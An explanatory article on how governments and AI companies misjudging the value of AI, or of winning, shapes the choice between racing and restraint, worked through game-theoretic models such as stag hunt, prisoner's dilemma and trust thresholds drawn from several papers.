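# Misperceived benefits of AI and cooperation in AI development races

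## What does it mean to misjudge the benefits of AI in a race?

A technological race is a competition to develop something new in which the first to succeed gets the largest reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, took this definition from economics and applied it to companies that build artificial intelligence. Politicians and commentators now describe relations between the United States and China in similar terms. Broadly, a participant can either race, by developing as fast as possible, or restrain, by slowing down and accepting limits for the sake of safety. Much of the literature calls these choices "defect" and "cooperate". Which option looks better depends on what the participant thinks advanced AI is worth and what it expects its rivals to do, and it can be wrong about either.

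### What the racers hope to gain

The leading companies are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with Chinese competitors such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite estimates that AI could bring in up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. They also mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Companies also have motives besides money. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others. They treat companies as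 pure profit-seekers only to study a bad case.

Governments hope AI will bring economic growth, scientific results and military strength, and they want to be safe from a rival that gets it first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect American statements of this last aim in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the need to "slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear whether China's leaders see a race at all. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, they do not obviously talk or act as if they were trying to be first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

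Unlike the other goals, safety from a rival's lead has value only because there is a rival. A new medicine would be worth having even if no other country existed. So it helps to separate the absolute gain from AI, which a country or company enjoys whoever else has it, from the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to be first than second. Abraham and colleagues' model separates them by giving one payoff to the country that develops AGI first and another to the second country, which also gains because it can still adopt the technology once it spreads. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where coming first brings no extra benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a starker version, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus the product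 of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". If that coefficient is one, equal progress by both sides adds nothing to the security of either.

A large absolute gain can make a racer impatient, since each year of delay is a year without it. But a racer has a reason to arrive before the others only if winning brings an advantage over them. For companies, Askell and colleagues trace that advantage to patents and secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They add that latecomers have advantages too, such as copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes in the market, and that an AI race may have no finish line, so whoever leads would have to keep defending that lead.

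### Wrong about the prize, or wrong about the rival

An actor's perceived benefit from advanced AI is what it believes it would gain, and this belief drives its decisions whether or not it is right. Roussel and colleagues make this point about states. Robert Jervis made the same point earlier in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he argued that the leaders who decide foreign policy act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match the real danger.

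A first-order misperception is a wrong belief about what AI, or winning the race, is worth. For example, a company might expect that building the first AI able to replace a software engineer will secure its customers for ten years, and cut its safety testing short to get there. If two competitors have equally good systems six months later and the customers are leaving, the company overestimated the value of winning, even though it read its competitors' intentions correctly. An actor can also underestimate the value of AI and neglect it.

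A second-order misperception is a wrong belief about what a rival wants or thinks AI is worth. Suppose one government wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals, but another is convinced that the first wants it for military domination. The second government may understand the technology very well and still race for no good reason.

Misperception is mutual when each side makes this sort of mistake about the other. Two companies might each be willing to delay a release by six months for testing if the other did the same, but assume the other would refuse. Neither makes the offer, and each then sees the other's haste as confirmation. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning that treating companies as driven by profit alone can be self-fulfilling.

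People often confuse misjudging the benefits of AI with misjudging a rival's capability, meaning how good its systems are and how soon it might win. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that the available measurements are imprecise and often inaccurate. But an analyst with a perfect inventory of Chinese chips and models would still not know what Chinese leaders want to do with them, or how much worse off the United States would be in second place. Roussel and colleagues therefore use separate variables for the gap in capability and the winner's advantage. The distinction also arose in the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of the programme argued the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead.

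### Four games

Game theory can show each side's preferences in a table. One side picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds each side's payoff. For now, the payoffs are illustrative ranks, from 4 for the outcome a side likes best to 1 for the one it likes least. The first number in each cell is the United States' rank and the second is China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
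|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so its best reply is to restrain. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so its best reply is to race. The same goes for China. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. This game has two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. Roussel and colleagues compare it to two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will choose.

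The table shows a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. All the hunters prefer the stag, but Jervis explains that one might still leave because he worries that another may misunderstand the situation, lose his self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or doubt somebody else. Voicing such a suspicion gives the others a reason to leave first.

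Swapping the top two ranks makes each side prefer racing alone to joint restraint. Racing is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best reply whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the bottom two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma gives chicken, and swapping its middle two gives deadlock. In the table below, "racing alone" means racing while the rival restrains, and "restraining alone" means restraining while the rival races.

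| Game | Each side's preferences, best to worst | Equilibrium | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | joint restraint, racing alone, joint race, restraining alone | joint restraint or joint race | Both sides think a race too dangerous to be worth winning, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. |
| Prisoner's dilemma | racing alone, joint restraint, joint race, restraining alone | joint race | Both would prefer shared limits to an arms race, and both would cheat on them to get ahead. |
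| Chicken | racing alone, joint restraint, restraining alone, joint race | one races, the other restrains | A joint race looks so disastrous that each side would give way to a rival that was sure not to stop. |
| Deadlock | racing alone, joint race, joint restraint, restraining alone | joint race | Both see so much benefit and so little danger that they would turn down a mutual pause. |

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes an AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject the comparison with chicken, which they illustrate with a film scene where two teenagers drive at a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They consider AI closer to a stag hunt. According to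 an August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be compared with the benefits of winning.

Even the time horizon can matter. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in any single round, since two reckless players earn more than two careful ones. But risk builds up over the rounds, and if it gets high enough, two careful players earn more over the whole race.

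Real officials do rank outcomes this way, and they can leave one out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on competing British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone and both built, and favoured building, but he never mentioned the case in which neither did. Roussel and colleagues quote an argument with a similar gap from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it is an argument only against unilateral restraint and does not address how joint restraint compares with a joint race.

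A first-order misperception changes a side's ranking of its own outcomes, so it may put that side in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock when a correct estimate would have put it in a stag hunt. A second-order misperception gives a side the wrong ranking of its rival's outcomes. If the side's dominant strategy is to race, this mistake doesn't change a one-off decision, because it would have raced anyway. In a stag hunt, the mistake can determine whether the side races or cooperates, because its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Askell and colleagues allow for such cases in their definition of a collective action problem. They adapt an older definition, in which each party gains by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", and replace those words with "given what we expect others will do".

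Private information makes second-order mistakes possible. Each side knows its own ranks but has to guess the other's. Game theorists call the hidden characteristics behind a government's ranks, such as how highly it values winning, its type. Behaviour is a poor guide to type because a joint race is an equilibrium in three of the four games. A government in a stag hunt that races out of fear can look the same as one that would never accept a pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a state that may soon gain a decisive lead through AI. The state knows whether it would use that lead against its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not, and may attack out of fear before the lead is complete. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, assume that both countries have the same information and the same perceptions of benefit and risk. In their model, the two countries can be wrong together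 about what AGI is worth, but neither can misread how the other values it.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the idea that fear alone can drive two peaceful states to arm. Most later writers use Jervis's version, that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended. AI poses the same difficulty. A government may pay for a large computing centre to avoid falling behind, and its rival may see the centre as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues fear that even if China is not racing now, it could start out of fear, because Americans keep announcing that a race is on.

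Misperception makes the dilemma worse. Jervis argues that a state sure of its own good intentions tends to assume that its rival is sure of them too, so it takes the rival's alarm as proof of aggression. He also describes the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s had learned to look for insecurity behind a rival's demands, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma varies, and that states able to survive being cheated can wait and see. Rosato (2026) disagrees in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always caught in the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, knowing more about a rival's motives would help less than one might hope. Jervis himself concedes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a rival that is content today may not be content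 later.

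## How does the perceived value of AI change the choice between racing and restraint?

Two rivals' rankings of the possible outcomes show which game they are in, but not how wrong a belief has to be to move them into a different one. Working that out requires payoff formulas in which the value of AI is a variable. Several researchers have written such formulas, but they disagree about whether the most important error is overrating AI itself, overrating the value of finishing first, or misjudging how soon the technology will arrive. Much of the disagreement arises because they define restraint differently.

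### Overrating AI itself

In a simple model from 2018, two states can develop AI together under an agreed safety regime. A state restrains by keeping to the regime, and races by also running a covert project of its own. Its choice depends on the benefit it perceives in AI, b, and the harm it expects if AI goes wrong, h. It also depends on the state's estimates of the probability that a national project produces beneficial AI, g, or harmful AI, r. For the joint project, these probabilities are G and R, and the state's share of the benefits is d. Each payoff is the expected benefit minus the expected harm, and harm from any project falls on both states.

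| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | Gdb − Rh | 0.375b − 1.75 |
| It races alone | Gdb + gb − Rh − rh | 1.075b − 3.85 |
| It restrains alone | Gdb − Rh − rh | 0.375b − 3.85 |
| Both race | gb − 2rh | 0.7b − 4.2 |

The last column uses the model's own example of a deadlock, in which a national project has a 70% chance of going well and a 30% chance of doing harm. The joint project is only slightly safer, at 75% and 25%. The states split its benefits equally, and h is 7. In the original example b is 13, so a joint race is worth 4.9 and joint restraint only 3.125.

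With everything else fixed, the choice between racing and restraint depends on b. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.7b − 4.2 exceeds 0.375b − 3.85, or when b is above about 1.08. If the rival restrains, racing is better when 1.075b − 3.85 exceeds 0.375b − 1.75, or when b is above 3. Both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint when b is above about 7.54. Below about 1.08, neither state wants to race, and as b rises past that point, the two states move through three of the four games from the previous section.

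| Perceived benefit b | Game | What a state does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.08 | Restraint dominates | Restrains whatever the rival does |
| 1.08 to 3 | Stag hunt | Does what it expects the rival to do |
| 3 to 7.54 | Prisoner's dilemma | Races, but would prefer joint restraint |
| Above 7.54 | Deadlock | Races, and prefers a joint race |

A first-order misperception therefore matters only when it moves a state across one of these boundaries. Suppose AI is really worth 2. A state that believes it is worth 2.9 overrates it by almost half but is still in a stag hunt. A state that believes it is worth 4 will race even against a rival that is certain to restrain. If AI is really worth 4 and a state believes it is worth 13, the state races in either case, so the mistake does not change a one-off decision. It does affect diplomacy, because the state would reject an enforceable agreement that it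 would have welcomed if it had valued AI correctly.

A single state that overestimates the value of AI can start a race. If AI is worth 2 and one state believes it is worth 4, that state races. The other state, which values AI correctly, then gets −3.1 by restraining and −2.8 by racing, so it races too if it expects the first to race. Joint restraint would have given each state −1.

These boundaries depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma starts as low as 3 because a state that cheats keeps its full share of the joint project and also runs a full national project. Since its share is the same whether or not it cheats, a state will cheat whenever its own project looks worthwhile by itself (0.7b greater than 0.3 × 7). If cheating cost a state its share, the boundary would rise to about 6.5.

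The probabilities matter even more. In the deadlock example, the regime barely reduces the danger, so the states prefer a joint race once b is about 1.08 times h. In another example, national projects are as likely to do harm as good and a joint project succeeds 90% of the time, so b would have to be 18 times h before the states preferred a joint race. If an agreement makes AI much safer, states can still prefer it to racing even when they believe the benefits are much larger than the harms.

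The payoffs in the stag hunt range are also odd because they are all negative. If having no AI counts as zero, both states would be better off without it, but the model doesn't let them choose that. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does include the option. Joint restraint there means that nobody builds superintelligence and everybody gets zero. A side that builds alone either wins or, with some probability, loses control and brings doom on everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected payoff once the probability of doom passes 10%, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If doom is 99 times as bad, the game changes at 1%.

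Overrating winning raises this switching point. A government that values winning at three times its true worth would see doom as only three times as bad as winning is good, and would stay in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 25%. If the real risk were 15%, this mistake would keep it in the dilemma. One reader of the post objected that someone in power might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could mean not dying of old age. The author replied that heads of AI companies might well think this way, but that most government decision-makers do not consider life extension.

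How bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on the switching point, because there is no race to lose when the rival has stopped building. This holds only if restraint means that nobody builds. The result is hard to reconcile with speeches that warn about falling behind China.

### Overrating first place

Many proposals for restraint would only slow AI development down. If somebody will build AGI anyway, both sides can expect to benefit from it eventually, so the reason to race is the advantage the winner would get.

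In a model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of being first, but a country that shows restraint while its rival races has a lower chance, x. If either country races, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents risks such as misuse, loss of control and war. A country that races against a rival showing restraint therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what they call a coordination game, with the same ranking of outcomes as a stag hunt.

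Suppose x is 0.3, first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4 and the cost is 1.5. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the countries are in a stag hunt. If both believe that AGI is worth 10 more to whoever has it, first or second, the gain is still 1.2. But if they overrate only first place, at 14, the gain rises to 2 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They are also in a prisoner's dilemma if they underrate only second place, at 1, because the gain is then 1.8.

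In this model, a government can be very optimistic about AI without having any more reason to race, provided it expects the benefits to spread. This follows from two assumptions. The first is that racing does not bring the benefits forward, so two racing countries get the same prize as two restrained ones, minus the cost of racing. This also rules out a deadlock. The second is that the cost stays the same however large the rewards become, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions worth relaxing.

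Roussel and colleagues have a richer version, in which the two states need not be equally capable and catastrophe can be worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both states C, measured against the value of a safe win. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes on this scale. If s is a state's own safety level and t is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

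(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's safety level. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, on who is racing, and on σ, a measure of uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When σ is low, small differences in speed decide the race. For example, if two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

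Two thresholds for C follow. A state pauses in response to a paused rival if C is at least

W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−k)) × (rival's base chance of winning) − 1

and it pauses even in response to a racing rival if C is at least

sW/(1 − s) × (e^k − 1) × (rival's base chance of winning) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racer, k is (1 − s)/σ, and the base chance is the chance when both states make the same choice. Both thresholds rise with W, so a state that thinks it would gain more by being first must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

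Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is a coordination game, like the stag hunt. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the lagging state races. Equal rivals have identical thresholds, so Subversion cannot occur between them. The other three worlds depend on C and W as follows.

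| Winner's advantage W | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | C below about 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | C below about 0.81 | C from 0.81 to 5.91 | C above 5.91 |

Suppose losing control would harm each of two equal states by 1.2, slightly more than a safe win is worth. If the winner's true advantage is 0.7, they are in a trust game, but if they believe that the winner takes all, they are in a forced race. The payoffs at this level of harm show why.

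| Belief about W | Both pause | Races alone | Both race | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If its rival has paused, a state expects to do slightly better by pausing too when it holds the correct belief, but by racing when it holds the exaggerated one. The switch comes at a perceived advantage of about 0.85. When both states make this mistake, they race, and by the true values each gets 0.37 instead of the 0.65 it would have got from a mutual pause. They also take on a 15% chance of catastrophe that the pause would have avoided.

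Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leave giving each state its own belief about that cost to future work. The calculation above extends their model by treating W as a belief, and it assumes that both states make the same error. If only one state overrates first place, that state races, and the other does better by racing too (0.37 against 0.24), provided it knows what its rival believes. The next section covers the case where it has to guess.

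Overrating AI as a whole can make either racing or pausing more attractive. C is a ratio, so if a state doubles the value it places on both first and second place without changing its view of the danger, C halves. If W is 1, a fall in C from 2 to 1 would turn a trust game into a forced race. But if the state adds the same amount to both values, the gap between them stays the same and pausing becomes more attractive, because a catastrophe would destroy something more valuable. As in the RAND model, the dangerous mistakes are the ones that widen the gap.

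When one state is ahead, overestimating the advantage of winning can change one side's choice and not the other's. Suppose the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, with σ still at 0.1 and C at 3. If the true advantage is 0.7, both states pause. If the state behind thinks the winner takes all, it races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. The front-runner still does better by pausing, and would pause even if it made the same mistake. An American official worried about exaggerated talk of winning might therefore have more reason to worry about its effect on leaders in Beijing than on those in Washington, at least if the United States has a large lead.

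These results depend on the model's assumptions. If σ is 0.2, the trust game begins at a cost of about 0.76 even when the winner takes all, so there is no longer a forced race at a cost of 1.2. If racing is safer than Roussel and colleagues suppose, the forced race is harder to avoid. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, it extends to a cost of about 2.9. Equal rivals will pause, whatever they believe about first place, if they think losing control would be more than about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who expects extinction could easily put the cost that high.

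Roussel and colleagues think governments do not yet fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, but that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and to the Bletchley Declaration later that year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. These are fair evidence that concern had spread, but weaker evidence that any government had come to fear losing control more than losing the race, and only that would change the game.

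### Returns along the way

A single choice between racing and restraint leaves out most of what AI companies and governments do, which is to invest year after year and collect returns before anyone has AGI. Abraham and colleagues add this in a second version of their model. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p. The countries then receive an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and play another round. If each country keeps to one strategy throughout, joint restraint is stable when:

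(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (interim return from joint restraint) − (interim return from racing alone)

The bracket on the left is the net gain from racing in the one-shot game, and it carries more weight the sooner the countries expect AGI. In the earlier illustration, countries that overestimated the value of first place as 14 had a net gain of 0.5. If they see a 50% chance of AGI in each round, restraint has to yield 0.5 more per round than racing to deter them. If they see a 10% chance, it has to yield only about 0.06 more. An exaggerated prize is therefore more dangerous when countries believe AGI is imminent. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

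That conclusion holds only if restraint earns more than racing before AGI arrives, which may not be the case. A company that releases models faster than its competitors would normally expect to earn more from them. Suppose racing alone brings in 0.1 more per round, and the countries correctly value first place at 10, so that the danger outweighs the prize by 0.3. Joint restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is above 25%. Below that, the danger is too remote to offset the interim profits. In this case, the belief that AGI is far away leads to a race. So whether an error about timelines helps or hurts depends on how much racing earns before AGI. The companies probably know much more about this than outside analysts do.

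Restraint is easier to sustain when countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called grim trigger, in which both countries show restraint until one races, and then both race for good. A country tempted to race must therefore weigh one round of advantage against a permanent race and its risks. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds as long as (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c. Countries that overrate first place at 14 would be trapped in a race in the one-shot game, but under grim trigger they can sustain restraint unless they think AGI has at least a 75% chance of arriving in the current round.

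This is encouraging, but, as Abraham and colleagues stress, it depends on each country noticing when the other starts to race. It also depends on patience, because the formula gives a catastrophe many rounds away the same weight as one in the next round, while a leader facing an election in two years may give it less.

### When a correct estimate does not help

Root (2026), in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In Root's one-shot game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Because the game is a prisoner's dilemma, both governments could sabotage each other even if they knew exactly how much growth they were giving up. Better estimates of the joint gains would help only if they led each government to expect more from cooperating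 with a cooperative rival than from sabotaging it.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each of these makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find the opposite for repeated play, so a long relationship does not necessarily favour restraint. Root finds conditions for cooperation only with the last extension, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and proliferation. In Root's model, as in the others, fear of a shared disaster makes restraint possible, and an inflated prize undermines restraint by outweighing that fear.

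Tan disagrees even with this. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race, when each side is deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The side that deploys pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader takes most of its value V while the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer the same catastrophe, D. Tan then compares leading with following:

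- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe, D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so a side prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. For example, if I is 1, π is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing, each side will rush to deploy as soon as it thinks AGI is worth more than 2. If D is 20, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 22. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where both sides rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off. A larger D widens this region because it raises only the upper threshold.

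Perceptions of the prize therefore matter even more in this model than in the others, since fear cannot offset them. A developer that believes AGI is worth 3 when it is really worth 1.5 will rush when it should have waited. The share it expects the follower to get matters just as much. If it expected the follower to get a quarter of the value, it would wait if AGI were worth less than 4, and if it expected an equal split, it would never rush. This is why Tan recommends that rivals agree in advance to share the proceeds.

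Tan also considers a developer that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The harm from a catastrophe, D, then no longer cancels out of the developer's decision, and it speeds up the race. The developer's incentive to deploy rises by D times the difference in safety. If D is 20 and the developer believes its AGI is ten percentage points safer, the incentive rises by 2, twice the investment cost in the example, so the developer would rush even if it expected no profit. The heads of several leading AI companies have defended their part in the race on similar grounds, Tan notes, but they cannot all be right that their own AI would be the safest.

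Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about fear because their models start at different points. As Tan points out, Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, when joint restraint can still prevent the catastrophe. In Tan's model, the rival is already accelerating, and there is no outcome in which neither side deploys. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, but a side that holds back gains none of this extra safety, because its rival deploys when it would have. If holding back led the rival to wait even a few months, the risk would be lower for the follower than for the leader, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan's result therefore depends on how convinced each side is that the other will not wait.

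## What happens when each side misjudges what the other wants?

In a stag hunt, an actor that values AI correctly can still end up in a race it does not want because it misjudges how much its rival values AI. How large the error must be to cause such a race depends on the payoffs.

### How much trust restraint needs

Askell and colleagues give a simple condition. Let p be the probability, in an actor's own estimate, that its rival will restrain. The actor's payoff is a if both restrain, b if it restrains alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. (Here b is a payoff, not the benefit of AI.) The actor should restrain when

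p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is its expected payoff from restraining and the right side its expected payoff from racing. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint pays:

(d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)]

A side loses d − b by restraining when its rival races, and gains a − c by restraining when its rival restrains too. In a prisoner's dilemma a − c is negative, so restraining leaves a side worse off however much it trusts its rival.

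In the previous section's model, two states can develop AI together or run covert projects. A state that values AI at 2 gets a payoff of −1 if both states show restraint and −2.8 if both race. It gets −3.1 if it shows restraint while its rival races, and −1.7 if it races while its rival shows restraint. Restraint therefore lowers its payoff by 0.3 if the rival races and raises it by 0.7 if the rival also shows restraint. This makes its trust threshold 30%, meaning that restraint is the better choice only if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to do the same.

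Askell and colleagues draw five factors from their condition, one for each letter in it. The last column of the table shows how the 30% threshold changes if the relevant payoff shifts by 0.2 in the direction that favours restraint.

| Factor | Belief that favours restraint | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably restrain (higher p) | 30%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more (higher a) | 25% |
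| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less (higher b) | 12.5% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less (lower c) | 25% |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worse (lower d) | 12.5% |

All five are beliefs, because an actor decides based on the payoffs it expects. Askell and colleagues point out that one can therefore change them either by changing the world, for example by rewarding responsible development, or by correcting a false belief. In this example, exposure and the shared downside matter most, because the state needs only 30% confidence that its rival will cooperate, and at that level it is mostly weighing what happens if the rival races.

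The formula also shows that some first-order errors are more harmful than they looked. A state that values AI at 2.9 when it is really worth 2 is still in a stag hunt, but its trust threshold is about 89%. It would show restraint only if it were at least that confident its rival would too, and few governments are that confident in each other.

Askell and colleagues also argue that if one company visibly comes to trust another, the other should trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust should make the other trust it less. They make an exception for games like chicken, where an actor that feels sure its rival will hold back does better by racing. If two governments in such a game each wrongly thought the other would never back down, both would back down, and their mistake would prevent a race.

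### Two states that would both rather restrain

Suppose two states each value AI at 2, but each is convinced that the other values it at 5. A state that valued AI at 5 would race whatever its rival did. Against a restrained rival, it would get 1.53 by racing and 0.13 by restraining itself, and against a racing rival, it would get −0.70 by racing and −1.98 by restraining itself. Since each state expects the other to race, both race and each gets −2.8. If they had judged each other correctly, they could both have restrained themselves and got −1.

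A state's mistake about its rival causes a race only if the state is confident in it. If the state sees at least a 30% chance that its rival also values AI at 2, and expects such a rival to restrain itself, it does best to restrain itself too. Even being 60% sure that the rival is bent on racing would not be enough to cause a race. The threshold is this low only because restraining alone is hardly worse than a joint race in this example. If restraining alone were worth −4.9 instead of −3.1, perhaps because the loser would be at the winner's mercy, the threshold would be 75%, and a 30% suspicion that the rival is bent on racing would be enough to cause a race.

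Correcting a mistake about the rival does not always help. The table gives three cases, with state A's payoff listed first.

| True values | Mistake | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 | Each thinks the other is at 5 | Both race: −2.8, −2.8 | Both can restrain: −1, −1 |
| Both 5 | Each thinks the other is at 2 | Both race: −0.70, −0.70 | Both race: −0.70, −0.70 |
| A at 2, B at 5 | A thinks B is at 2 and trusts it | A restrains, B races: −3.1, 1.53 | Both race: −2.8, −0.70 |

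When both states value AI at 5, learning the truth about the other would not change either state's choice, but it could still matter to diplomats. If each state wrongly thought the other was in a deadlock, neither would propose an enforceable agreement, even though both would accept one.

In the third case, correcting State A's mistake removes the only restraint in the race. A gains slightly from learning the truth, but B loses a good deal, and the expected harm from AI accidents rises from 3.85 to 4.2 for each state. A third country that shared the danger but none of the benefits would have preferred A to stay mistaken.

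### Why one correct belief is not enough

The two states in the earlier example both value AI at 2. If only A learns this, B still thinks that A values AI at 5, so B races. If A knows about B's mistake, A races too, and the outcome is the same as before. If A does not know, it holds back and gets −3.1, which is worse than the −2.8 it would have got without learning the truth.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, prove a general version of this. Each player in their game is either normal, with stag hunt preferences, or "bad", always taking the aggressive action. Peace is possible only if the probability of a bad rival is below a cutoff for both players. With the payoffs above, that cutoff is 70%, which is equivalent to the 30% trust threshold. Suppose everybody knows that one player is normal, but that player thinks its rival is probably bad. The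 trusted player will be aggressive out of fear, and its rival, even if normal, will anticipate this and be aggressive too.

Correcting each state's belief separately may not be enough either. Each government's spies might secretly and accurately report that the rival values AI at only 2. Each government would then know the truth about the other without knowing that the other had learned the truth about it. A may reason that B still thinks A is committed to racing and will therefore race, so A should race too. If B reasons the same way, both will race even though each wants restraint and knows that the other does too.

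Telling A that B has read an accurate report would help, but then B would have to know that A knows this, and so on. Common knowledge removes every layer of doubt. Unlike two secret reports, a joint public statement can create common knowledge, because each side sees the other hear it. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation between companies, and that misunderstandings are a particular danger between countries with different languages and cultures. Joint restraint doesn't require perfect common knowledge, since each side needs only 30% confidence that the other will show restraint. Even perfect common knowledge wouldn't guarantee joint restraint, because both sides racing is still an equilibrium.

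### The perceptual dilemma

Evidence that real rivals have been in this position comes mainly from the nuclear arms race. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union held different pictures of the payoffs, and that neither picture matched the true ones. He called this a perceptual dilemma and challenged the usual view that the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. His evidence came from surveys of the United States Senate and of a group who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and from the two governments' public declarations.

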